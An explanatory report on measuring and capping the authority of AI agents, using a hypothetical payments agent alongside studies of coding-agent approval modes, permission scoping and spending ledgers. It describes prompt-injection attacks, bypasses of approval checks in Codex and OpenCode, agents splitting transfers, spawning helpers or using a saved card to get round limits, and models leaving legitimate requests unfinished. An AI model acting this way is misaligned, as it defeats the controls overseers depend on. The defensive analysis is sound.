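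Unlike OpenCode's Plan mode, Gemini CLI's removes the shell, which cuts the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76. In all three products, most of the authority comes from general command execution, because one shell can start hundreds of other programs. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor measure of its power.

Gemini's model reviewer is the clearest case of separation in the study. In Yolo mode, which asks the user to confirm almost nothing, turning on the reviewer lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468 and gives the reviewer 0.450. The system can still reach the same 552 outcomes, but a single principal can produce only eleven of them alone, because those finish before the reviewer sees them.

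Replacing a human reviewer with a model can also add another agent with considerable access and authority of its own. In Codex's Ask mode, the user reviews 279 outcomes and scores 0.233. In Auto mode, a model called Guardian reviews the same 279 outcomes but scores 0.457, because it can also cause 134 others on its own, mostly by reading things.

The researchers also found ways around some of the approval checks in Codex and OpenCode, which they reported privately to both developers in September 2026. A check on individual commands can miss a forbidden command that reaches the computer in an unexpected form. Even after getting past the check, an agent confined by a sandbox still needed a reviewer's approval to act outside it, but an agent without a sandbox could avoid review altogether. For the payments agent, a limit that the bank enforces serves the same purpose as the sandbox.

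*m* can only be interpreted alongside *v*. Gemini's Plan mode is more restricted than its Default mode because it can do so little, but its *m* is lower (1.09 versus 1.86), which on its own would suggest less separation.

### What the scores depend on

All the results come from particular versions of three coding agents, which their developers may have changed since. The results describe what can happen and count every possible outcome equally, however often it occurs, even if it never does. Nobody has published such an audit for an agent that does a company's paperwork, and that audit would need its own list.

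Whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the scores. Suppose the payments company's auditor splits "enter an invoice" into five outcomes, one for each currency. The list grows from five outcomes to nine, and *m* falls from 1.4 to 1.22, although the agent and its reviewer work as before. A company that wants to compare one quarter with the next should use the same list for both.

Chen and colleagues weight all outcomes equally, which they describe as a convention and not a judgment that all are equally harmful. That convention is hard to defend for a payments agent. If releasing a payment counts for 60% of the total and each of the other four actions for 10%, then with a reviewer in place *m* rises from 1.4 to 1.7, the agent scores 0.65, and the reviewer scores 0.35. The reviewer has the same power as before, but its score now reflects that it reviews the action that can empty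 the account.

Missed routes are more worrying, because the auditor doesn't know about them. For example, the payments agent could create a near-duplicate supplier. Suppose the outcome on the list is "the records direct a supplier's money to a new account". An auditor who overlooks the duplicate will conclude that this takes two principals, when the agent can do it alone. The true *m* is 1.2, the agent's true score is 0.9, and the reviewer's is 0.1. In general, a missed route makes *v* too low and the number of principals required for an outcome too high, and both errors make a system look safer than it is.

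The scores also depend on counting every reviewer as a separate principal, however careless or dependent. Codex's Ask and Auto modes have the same *m*, although a person reviews in one and a model in the other. The payments manager stopped refusing payments in the spring but still counted as a full second principal until November, when the approvals formally ended. An *m* above 1 means that another principal must approve the action, but that principal may never refuse.

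### Why a standard concentration index misleads

Economists have a much older measure of concentration that might also apply to agents. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index squares each participant's share of a market and adds up the squares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market, which produce an index of 2,600. A monopoly has the maximum index of 10,000, and the department considers a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing by 10,000 puts the index on a scale from 0 to 1.

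Applying the index to authority requires dividing each principal's score by the total to get its share. When the payments agent works alone, its share is 1 and so is the index. Adding the reviewer makes the shares 0.8 and 0.2, and the index falls to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Adding the clone as well gives scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which total 1.8. The shares are then 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, and the index falls to about 0.41.

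| Arrangement | *m* | Agent's score | Clone's score | Reviewer's score | Herfindahl–Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | – | 1.00 |
| Agent and reviewer | 1.4 | 0.8 | – | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Agent, clone and reviewer | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The fall from 1 to 0.68 reflects a real loss of authority, since the agent can no longer pay anyone without approval. The further fall to 0.41 doesn't reflect a loss by anyone. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of equal-sized holders, an interpretation that *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, also uses. By this measure, the second fall took the company from 1.5 holders of authority to about 2.5, which could be mistaken for progress.

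If a company kept adding clones, the index would fall to about 0.16 with five, below the department's threshold for high concentration, and under 0.10 with nine, below the threshold for moderate concentration. All ten agents could then add suppliers and enter invoices without asking anyone.

The index works for markets because one firm's share limits the others'. If one firm supplies 30% of the steel, the others can supply at most 70%. Authority doesn't divide up that way, so converting it into shares makes the agent and its clone look like competitors when they aren't. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to measure power, raises the related objection that the index, as an aggregate, can't show who has to combine with whom.

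It is better suited to quantities that add up, such as the money each agent paid out last month, but these measure activity rather than authority. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applied a similar calculation to groups of AI agents working on shared tasks. As the groups grew from 8 agents to 512, the effective number of contributors fell from 88% of the group to 64%, so larger groups relied more heavily on a few busy members. The less active members may have had just as much authority. For example, a payments agent that has been idle all year can still empty the account.

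### Voting power

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) addresses a version of the grouping problem by calculating in advance how much power a set of voting rules gives each member of a legislature. Shapley and Shubik warned that such rules can hide an unintended bias. The payments agent likewise gained its authority through rules whose effect nobody intended.

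In the Shapley-Shubik index, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A member's power is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

For a payment that needs both the agent and the reviewer, whoever joins second is pivotal, so each has a power of 1/2. Averaged over the five outcomes, the agent gets 0.8 and the reviewer 0.2, as in AuthorityLens. The two methods give different results once the clone is added. Three principals can join in six orders. The reviewer is pivotal in the four where at least one copy of the agent has already joined, and each copy is pivotal in only one. For the three outcomes without review, whichever copy joins first is pivotal, so each gets 1/2. Averaged over the five outcomes, each copy now has about 0.37 and the reviewer 0.27.

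By this index, the agent lost more than half its power when it was cloned. Relying on that result would be dangerous for someone worried about theft, because the agent can still do everything it could do before. The drop does reflect a real change, since the agent could previously stop every payment by refusing to work. Now the company can use the copy instead, and only the reviewer can block every payment. AuthorityLens's score is suited to judging what harm an agent could do, while the voting index is a better measure of how much the company depends on it.

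Abeltino and colleagues also note that different voting indices can give the same actor quite different scores. The Banzhaf index, which counts coalitions regardless of the order in which members join, gives the payment reviewer 3/5, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives 2/3.

Splitting a voter can raise or lower its power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three players who each have two votes and a third of the power. One of them splits into two players with one vote each. If a motion needs all six votes, the pair's combined power on the Shapley–Shubik index rises to 1/2. If it needs five votes, their power falls to 1/6, and if it needs four, it stays at 1/3. The total number of votes is the same throughout. So if a company divides an agent in two and the pair's combined index falls, the company can't conclude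 that it has reduced their total authority.

### How far an agent's influence spans

AuthorityLens identifies who can produce each outcome on a list, so it can miss consequences that aren't listed. For example, the five-outcome list doesn't include the payments agent's influence over purchasing, which began in August. Parisel's theory of least autonomy, published in July 2026, instead starts from where in the company an agent acts and which other agents its actions might affect.

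Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams, and individual resources at the bottom. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest unit that contains both. If *D* is that unit's depth in the tree, counting the whole company as 0, and *F* is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, the distance is:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

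Ignoring sensitivity, the distance between two actions is 1/128 if they are in the same team, 1/32 if they share only a department, 1/8 if they share only a division, and 1/2 if they share only the company. Parisel calls this distance the blast radius. Security specialists more often use that phrase for everything an agent could reach or damage. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and authorization in agents, uses a definition closer to theirs.

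An influence graph then connects the agents. It has an arrow from one agent to another when they are in contact, through a shared resource or direct messages, and the distance between the actions involved reaches a threshold that the company chooses. For contact through a shared resource, that distance is the greatest one between anything the influencing agent can write and anything the influenced agent can read. Following the arrows from an agent shows whose actions count toward its effective autonomy.

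A system satisfies least autonomy if it passes three tests:

- No agent's effective autonomy may contain two actions that are further apart than a set limit.
- The company must have expressly allowed every arrow in the graph.
- No agents may form a harmful combination. This happens when one agent can approve another's access and a path of influence runs between them in either direction, or when influence joins parts of the company that its policy keeps apart.

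Parisel calls a failure of the last test collusion, but it doesn't require the agents to intend anything.

One pair from Parisel's example passes the first two tests and fails the last. A finance agent can write wire transfers and add to a queue of signing authorizations. An engineering agent reads that queue and the manifest for a software release. All the relevant distances have a sensitivity factor of 1.75. The finance agent's own actions are both in the finance department, so they are 1.75/32, or about 0.055, apart. Wire transfers and the release manifest share only a division, so they are 1.75/8, or about 0.219, apart. The company's threshold is also 0.219, so there is an arrow from the finance agent to the engineering agent.

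The finance agent's effective autonomy is now 0.219, well below the limit of 0.5, and the company has allowed the arrow. But an entry in the queue can authorize access to the release manifest, so the finance agent can approve access for an agent it can also influence. The analysis flags the pair. A reviewer who checked the two agents separately could easily have passed both.

The warning depends heavily on the threshold. If the company had chosen 0.22, there would be no arrow and no warning, even though the agents would be the same. Parisel leaves the choice to the company and suggests recording the reasons for it, which at least lets someone challenge the choice later.

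Distance on an organization chart is also an odd proxy for danger. The payments agent's five actions probably all fall within one accounts team, which would put them at most 2/128, or about 0.016, apart. An agent in Parisel's example that writes audit evidence and reads records held for lawsuits has a span of 0.875, more than fifty times greater. The payments agent easily passes the span test but can still steal. Two actions on the same record have a distance of zero, even if one reads it and the other erases it. Parisel acknowledges this and separately reports any agent that can approve its own access. That check would catch the payments agent only if the company had recorded which of the agent's actions authorize the others.

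The theory does better than a list of outcomes with the purchasing agent, which reads the supplier records that the payments agent writes. If purchasing is in a different division, the graph can show an arrow between the two agents as soon as the organization adds the new one. The method is therefore a reasonable way to decide which connections a person should examine.

Least autonomy is a design-time model, and Parisel offers no field data for it. The example company is invented, and the analysis leaves out time, the state of a workflow and approvals that apply only under certain conditions. Nobody has measured how many of the model's warnings would matter in a real company, or how many real problems it would miss.

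### How hard the agent is to replace

None of these methods directly measures reliance, which can give an agent power without any new permission. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, proposed that a department's power comes from coping with uncertainty for others, being hard to replace, and being central to other people's work. By October the payments agent fits this description, because nobody else knows how the exceptions work and the warehouse waits for it to match invoices before accepting deliveries.

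Financial regulators look for similar signs in the companies that supply AI to banks. In an October 2025 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested indicators of how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a bank could find a substitute.

A company can ask much the same about one agent using numbers it already has or could soon get:

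- How many processes stop within a day if the agent is off?
- What share of invoices, by value, does it handle?
- How long would a person or another system need to take over?

These figures are cruder than a power index but easier to explain to a manager. They don't account for theft, and a low score can be misleading because a clone can replace a copy that crashes, but not if the model both run on becomes unavailable.

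They do reflect the October step, when the clerk moved to another team. That move left *v*, *m* and the agent's score unchanged, because nobody gained or lost the ability to bring about any outcome, but it may have lengthened the time the company would need to replace the agent from a few days to several weeks.

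## Caps on what one agent may hold

A cap is a fixed upper limit on what one agent may hold, spend, combine or delegate. Current models don't reliably follow limits that are only written into a policy. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave twelve models office requests in a simulated company whose software did not block forbidden actions. In one task, a supervisor wants approval for a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's records has lowered it to 50,000. The models avoided the forbidden action in 88% of the runs that had one. The two most careful models, GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol, avoided it in 99.1%, but they left 15.8% and 11.6% of the legitimate requests unfinished, respectively.

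The models did worst on a task where the rule depended on a running total they couldn't always see, the amount of data the company had already sent across borders. When the records showed that the action was forbidden, six models went ahead in 2 of 18 runs. When the researchers hid the records needed to tell whether it was allowed, the models went ahead in 26 of 36. Zhao and Lin singled out this task afterwards because it had the worst result, and hiding the records had only a slight effect on most other tasks. But a spending limit also depends on a running total, so software outside the model should keep the count.

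A first draft of caps for the payments agent might look like this:

| Kind of cap | First draft | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission ceiling | The agent may never add suppliers, but keeps its other four actions | The accounting system |
| Task credential | Its login expires when the task ends | The service that issues logins |
| Limit on money | No payment above $5,000 | The bank |
| Limit on delegation | No helper may hold more than the agent does | The harness |
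| Ban on a combination | The agent may not change a supplier's bank details and pay that supplier in the same task | The accounting system |

Every line looks sensible, and the draft would still let a forger take a large sum.

### Permission ceilings

A permission ceiling lists every operation an agent may ever perform, and the system that holds the data or the money blocks all others. In the draft, the agent can no longer create a near-duplicate supplier, which removes one way to make a false payment.

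Caps tend to fail because they are too coarse. For example, a cap might allow an agent to release payments without limiting which ones. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, check whether it may make each call.

A finer cap also restricts the details of each tool call. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), software checks every call against rules such as "may send Slack messages, but only to Alice". A language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the task proceeds. A separate program compares each revision with the old rules, applying it immediately if it is narrower and holding it for approval if it is broader. If a malicious email fools the model into requesting more access, that request still needs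 approval.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% for agents running on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers automatically approved every broader rule to imitate a careless user. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted most attacks on its own, Progent cut the share from 6.8% to 0.5%.

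On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still worked, mostly because they used tools that the task seemed to need. This problem is acute for the payments agent because paying a forged invoice takes the same call as paying a real one. A rule about calls therefore helps only if it also lists the correct account for each supplier.

### Credentials that expire with the task

A cap on an agent's permissions has to cover everything its role might require, so the agent doesn't need most of those permissions at any given moment. An organization can instead issue a new credential for each task and let it expire when the task ends.

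In Silverlock's design, a person writes a template for each kind of task. The template for a nightly reconciliation might let the agent fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to one finance channel. When the task starts, the agent gets a credential that covers only these operations and lasts ten minutes. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends giving the agent one stable identity and granting it additional privileges only while a workflow needs them.

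Noyan measured how much this gains over a fixed role in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The test used 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of an invented company. Each task came with a label showing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan's system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

- The department's fixed ceiling includes it.
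- A small language model, trained on 500 of the tasks, predicts from the task's description that the task needs it.
- It doesn't complete a banned pair with another permission.

Noyan weighted each of the 15 permissions from 1 to 3 by risk and calculated how much of the total weight the system removed from an agent that would otherwise hold them all. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9%. Adding the predictions raised that to 84.4%, and the bans made no further difference. Limiting an agent by role therefore still left it with a great deal of authority that its current task didn't need.

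This score overstates how well strict systems work, because it also rises when a system removes a permission that the task needs. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. With ceilings and predictions together, 23% of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a needed permission and reach a precision of at least 0.90 in the permissions it granted, but no version met both targets. All the tasks were legitimate, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker words a task description to obtain more access.

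Privilege creep can still happen within a single task when an agent keeps access that only one step needed. If the payments agent had one credential for a full day of month-end work, it could change bank details hours after making the only change required. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes software that withdraws access as each step ends.

### Limits on money and helpers

A cap can limit how much money an agent spends or how many actions it takes. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposal for checking transactions, gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per month. The draft for the payments agent limits the size of each payment but not the total.

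Suppose a forged email persuades the agent that the company owes $60,000. The bank would refuse one payment of that size but accept fifteen payments of $4,000. Money launderers split transfers in the same way, and *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, tests whether an agent will split a large transfer to stay under a reporting threshold.

A limit of $25,000 a week would stop the agent after six payments, or $24,000. But it could make six more the next week and the last three the week after. A limit on total payments over time slows a theft, which helps only if somebody notices before the limit resets. The bank should also count the last seven days rather than the calendar week, because otherwise the agent could pay out $25,000 on Sunday and another $25,000 on Monday.

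Helper agents can also defeat the weekly limit. The draft's limit on delegation caps each helper's allowance at the payments agent's own, but it doesn't cap their total. If the payments agent starts five helpers, each with a fresh allowance, the six agents can pay out $150,000 a week without breaking the delegation limit. If each helper can start five more, the resulting 31 agents can pay out $775,000.

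Comparing a helper with its parent is more reasonable for ordinary permissions than for spending allowances, because allowances add up. Two agents with permission to read the same file can still read only that file, but two agents with an allowance of $25,000 each can spend twice as much as one. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a design for coding agents, gives a helper only the permissions its subtask needs, within a limit that the software sets before the agent reads any project text.

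Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated the same problem on a larger scale. Their imaginary company had fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, and could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a trading day. A price alert then gave all fifty agents a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, and losses averaged 2.4 times the $250,000 limit. The individual caps had been enough with ten agents, but with a thousand, losses reached 48 times that limit.

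Their remedy is a shared ledger. Before an order goes out, software that the agents can't alter estimates how much of the money the company could never recover. It then checks that charge against three budgets: the agent's, its workflow's and the whole company's. The order proceeds only if this holds for all of them:

already spent + reserved + new charge ≤ budget

The software reserves the charge in all three budgets in a single step, so two agents can't both claim the last $5,000. With the ledger in place, no run exceeded the company's tolerance. The researchers also had an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The individual caps let all of it through, while the ledger allowed $459,000 no matter how small the orders were. Halting every agent once losses reached the limit worked less well because the money was already gone. When reports of the losses arrived late, losses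 reached 2.2 times the limit.

With such a ledger, the payments agent, its helpers, and any agents the helpers started would all draw on the same $25,000.

However, the ledger depends on good estimates. The payments company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs when Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the charges, and in 77% when attackers disguised final transfers as refundable ones. The company can avoid most of this problem by charging every payment at its full amount, although its allowance will then run out sooner.

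### Bans on dangerous combinations

Parisel's limit on how far an agent's influence may span is one response to permissions that are dangerous only in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler. It allows an agent no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs, such as email from strangers.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
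- It can change state, for example by making a payment, or communicate externally.

The rule addresses prompt injection, which Meta regards as an unsolved weakness of all language models. To steal private data, an attacker has to get text to the agent, have it access the data, and have it send the data out. Removing any one of the properties blocks the attack. If a job needs all three, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it.

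The payments agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' invoices, uses the company's ledger and releases money. The company could restrict it to invoices from a verified supplier portal, although attackers can break into a supplier's account there. It could also bring back approval of each payment, but that would depend on the manager who began approving everything in the spring. Meta acknowledges that people may confirm a warning blindly, and that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, which here could include paying a trusted invoice twice.

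A ban that applies only within one session or task also leaves a gap. The draft forbids the agent from changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier in the same task, but the agent can still change the details in one task and pay in the next. The accounting system could close this gap by blocking the agent's payments to any account number the agent has ever entered.

Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet" makes a ban depend on what the agent has already read. In a nightly reconciliation, the harness closes the agent's routes to the payment processor before it lets the model see the processor's report. Later the agent reads a ledger entry in which someone has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the harness blocks it, even though the original template allowed support cases. Nobody can reopen the route during that task.

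Bans block more ordinary work when they apply to everything an agent might do. In Noyan's evaluation, they had no effect while the predictions worked, because the predictions never produced a banned pair. Noyan then turned the predictions off and applied the bans to the department ceilings. The bans removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6% of engineering's tasks, 22% of security's and 31% of data analysis's. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair. A ban that took effect only when an agent tried to use both should let those tasks through, but Noyan didn't test one. The finance department gained nothing from the bans because the company's policy exempted its staff from the relevant one, as they have to consult the database and write to outside auditors and vendors.

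### Routes around a cap

Suppose the bank now limits the agent and its helpers to $5,000 per transfer and $25,000 in any seven days. The agent might also have a login to an office-supplies website where the company has saved a credit card. Card payments don't go through the bank's transfer service, so they don't count toward these limits. The agent could start paying by card without meaning any harm. Yang and colleagues found that agents turn to broader tools when narrow ones return errors, and an agent may treat a refused transfer as another error.

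According to Parkinson and colleagues' work on elastic least privilege, the most demanding assumption behind any such limit is that every route by which the agent can act, including credentials stored inside its tools, passes through the software that keeps the count. Progent doesn't meet this assumption when it runs as a separate program between the agent and outside services, because it can't check tools built into the agent. Silverlock would enforce limits in both the harness and the network, so that a connection that bypasses one still meets the other. Network controls can often check only a connection's destination, though, so they may miss a connection that exceeds the agent's limits if it goes to an ordinary site, such as an office-supplies website.

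The payments company could put the saved card on the same ledger as the bank transfers, or remove the card from the website. Either fix works for a route the company knows about. To find other routes, it could search by outcome, as AuthorityLens does.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues combine several kinds of cap in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions that don't count against its budget. It can borrow more within limits that its owner defines, but each loan expires and uses up budget for as long as it lasts. A ceiling forbids certain combinations of permissions, however much budget the agent has. Helpers share their parent's budget, so an agent can't increase its budget by starting more of them.

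The price of a loan depends on its power. In the suggested weights, *w*, reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. The price also rises as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination's properties that the session already has, then:

cost per minute = (Σ *h* × *w*) / (1 − φ)

The factor *h* starts at 1 and increases with repeated requests. Under the Rule of Two, the price is 1.5 times the basic price for a session with one of the three properties, and three times the basic price for a session with two. A session can't acquire the third property, whatever its budget. Giving up access to private data doesn't lower the price, since the agent may remember what it read.

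In a worked example, a coding agent has 600 units, which refill at 5 a minute. To repair a failing build, it borrows permission to read the code, adds permission to write six minutes later, and returns both six minutes after that. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both permissions at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

In another task, the agent encounters a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The ceiling stops the agent from publishing, but it still gains access to eight private projects, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget runs out. Its owner receives one suspicious request covering 22 more projects instead of 22 separate prompts.

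These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how well it would work. The proposal is to show the agent the price of each choice in the hope that it picks the cheaper one, but nobody has tested whether models would. Earlier researchers suggested similar budgets for people but worried about burdening them with constant decisions, whereas a model can consider a price at every step without fatigue.

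Even if models ignored the prices, the budget would still limit how much authority an agent could borrow over time. It wouldn't limit harm in the same way, because copying a private project takes far less than 11 minutes. An attacker could also use up the budget to block the agent's legitimate work. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues recommend a ban or separate approval for each use. The payments agent could reasonably borrow access to old invoices under the budget, but not the power to release money.

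### What caps cost

The main argument against caps is that they make agents less useful, and in some tests they clearly did. Noyan's system left nearly a quarter of tasks without a permission they needed, but Progent caused little or no loss of usefulness on its benchmarks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues for measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

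A spending limit disrupts work mainly on unusual days. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a budget equal to the company's tolerance allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders that followed it. Some of the blocked orders might have been good ones. Once the budget ran out, ordinary orders also had to wait for it to refill. Letting an authority approve a limited number of exceptions restored 93% of that later business but added $75,000 of exposure. Before the payments company sets a cap, it can estimate the disruption by applying the proposed figures to last year's invoices. If one invoice in 25 is above $5,000, someone will have to handle those by hand.

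Requests for exceptions are a more persistent problem. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works out the fewest permissions a task needs and asks the user before granting new ones. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it had to prompt the user on about 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the kind of user. People who see that many prompts will probably stop reading them, as Claude Code's users seem to have done. Progent needed approval for only 6% of its rule changes on AgentDojo, because it automatically handled changes that narrowed permissions. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that a company can avoid many prompts by asking only when an agent needs more permissions than it has.

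If a cap gets in the way too often, staff will work around it. Silverlock observes that people who write access policies may grant too much to avoid support tickets. Microsoft warns about teams that make an agent an administrator to get a pilot project moving and never correct its access later. The clerk who lent the payments agent a login in July did something similar. A strict cap that pushes staff into lending logins may be worse than a looser one they can work within, because the company also loses track of who did what.

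It is also hard to know in advance which permissions a task needs. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the smallest sufficient set, the best proprietary models were right 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. Their system calculates this set from the bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail publish, and adds at most 7% to the running time.

But sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, describes an agent that has to read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One sufficient permission covers 286 operations across 10 services, including the power to change data. Another covers 565 operations across 27 services but is read-only. The better choice depends on whether the company worries more about damage or leaks. Xu found such conflicts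 in about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft's permission tables and 3.2% of those built from Google's. The tasks were based on the structure of the tables, not on agents at work, so the rates in practice could be quite different.

A company may not have to foresee the whole task, however. Xu also tried acquiring permissions one step at a time across 23,448 Google workflows, and in at least 98.8% of them the agent ended up with a smallest possible set of permissions for the entire workflow. The permissions would still have to expire after use, since agents in Yu and colleagues' simulations kept everything they gained on demand. A limit on money requires even less foresight, because the payments company can decide how much it can afford to lose in a week without predicting what the agent will do.

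## Reviewing, rotating and withdrawing authority

In December the payments agent could still change suppliers' bank details, seven months after the weekend when it needed that permission, because nobody was responsible for withdrawing it. Caps alone don't fix this, since the draft caps left the agent with four of its five actions and set no date to reconsider them. To take authority back, a company has to know what authority each agent holds and why, and be able to manage for a while without the agent.

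### A register with names and dates

A register lists every agent, the person who answers for it, and the reason and end date for each of its permissions. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a named owner and a written statement of its purpose. FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, adds a business justification for every permission and a version history, so that a reviewer can see when each one arrived. At a review in December, the payments agent's entry might look like this:

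| Permission | Reason on record | Last used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter invoices | The agent's original job | Today | Renew for six months |
| Reconcile the accounts | Late accounts in March | End of November | Renew until the next quarter-end |
| Change bank details | Bank merger, weekend of May 16 | Last week | Withdraw |
| Add suppliers | None (the clerk's login) | Yesterday | Withdraw, and change the clerk's password |
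| Release payments | Manager stopped approving in November | Today | Renew for 30 days, within the bank's limits |

Recent use alone would have saved the permission to change bank details, but the recorded reason shows that it should have ended in May.

A company that built its register by copying its access lists would miss the fourth row, because that permission is listed under the clerk's name. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes lending credentials to agents as common and recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it. Until agents have their own identities, whoever compiles the register will have to ask staff which credentials they have lent to agents.

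Registers also go out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points this out in a five-stage scale of how well companies control their agents. At the second stage, a company has an inventory and can tell during an incident which credentials exist, but not what they give access to or who owns them. At the third, it knows the owners, purposes and permissions and reviews them periodically, but it still can't tell whether an agent went beyond its purpose or permissions.

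### Renewing, removing and raising

An ordinary access review lets a permission continue unless somebody objects, while a renewal rule ends it unless somebody asks to keep it. The payments agent's leftover May permission lasted 228 days. A review on June 30 could have cut that to 44 days, and an expiry date of Monday, May 18 could have cut it to one.

Unnecessary permissions last much longer when reviewers miss some of them. With quarterly reviews and a perfect reviewer, a permission that becomes unnecessary at a random moment lasts another six or seven weeks on average. If the reviewer catches only one such permission in four at each review, the average is about ten and a half months.

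Renewal can also fail, because a busy owner may renew everything. A company with 200 agents, each holding 40 permissions, would face 32,000 decisions a year if it renewed them all quarterly. That many requests would encourage reflexive approval, as Claude Code's permission prompts do, and NIST also warns of this risk. It therefore makes sense to have people review only the permissions that can move money or grant access, and let software remove the minor ones after a period of disuse.

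Disuse also doesn't reliably show that an agent no longer needs a permission. An agent may need one only for the year-end accounts, and a rule that removes permissions after 90 days without use would remove it every spring, though this does little harm if the agent can borrow it again in December. Microsoft also recommends fresh approval whenever a workflow changes materially. This would have prompted a review in August, when the purchasing agent began to rely on the payments agent's records, even if no permission was due to expire.

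Deleting a permission from a list doesn't always stop an agent from using it, because many systems check an agent's rights when it logs in and then issue a token that works until it expires. NIST notes that some common kinds of token work for anyone who obtains them, and that people often leave them exposed in configuration files and logs. So the company also has to cancel the tokens and stop any helpers that hold copies. Microsoft adds that revocation is slow and incomplete when several agents share one secret. Afterwards, someone should try the forbidden action on a test supplier, by every route they can think of.

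Sometimes a company has good reason to raise a cap, such as when the payments agent receives a genuine invoice for $18,000 but its limit is $5,000. FINOS recommends that a person approve any temporary extra access, that the company log the request and the approval, and that the access end automatically. FINOS doesn't specify who should give the approval. The agent's owner is a poor choice because they get the complaints about late payments and will usually want a higher cap.

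A reasonable rule would let anyone lower a cap immediately but require someone outside the team, such as the head of finance, to approve an increase. The approval should name the supplier, the account and the amount, and expire after a day or two. If it named only the amount, someone could use it to get a forged invoice paid. The company should also count these increases, because a cap that needs raising every week is either too low or a sign that the agent's job has changed without approval.

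### Working without the agent

Withdrawing an agent's permissions doesn't restore what the staff have forgotten. Even if the company carried out every decision in the December review, the warehouse would still wait for the agent to match invoices, and only the agent would know why one supplier has two bank accounts.

Banks have long worried about depending on one person. In 1996 the US Federal Reserve advised them to keep employees in sensitive posts away from work for at least two consecutive weeks a year, while someone else did the job. An embezzler usually has to be present to keep a large theft hidden, altering records and answering questions, so a replacement has a fair chance of discovering it. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader whose hidden positions cost the French bank Société Générale €4.9 billion, told investigators that taking only four days off in 2007 should have alerted his managers.

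The Federal Reserve advises banks to cut off an absent employee's remote access and to make sure colleagues don't carry out the employee's instructions in the meantime. This matters even more for agents, whose absence is meaningless if their helpers and scheduled jobs keep running.

The payments company could run an absence drill by disabling the agent and its helpers for one week each quarter while two people pay the suppliers. They would reconcile the accounts from the bank's own statements instead of the agent's summaries, so they might find a false payment that the agent had covered up. They would also list every question they couldn't answer, and that list would become the documentation the company lacks. The drawback is that people would do about 8% of the year's work by hand.

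An employee's absence can expose a fraud if they have to keep adjusting the books to hide it. But a single payment to a forged account needs no such upkeep, so suspending an agent might not expose it. Sending one invoice in twenty to a person throughout the year would be less demanding and would keep somebody in practice, but it wouldn't reveal which other systems stop when the agent does.

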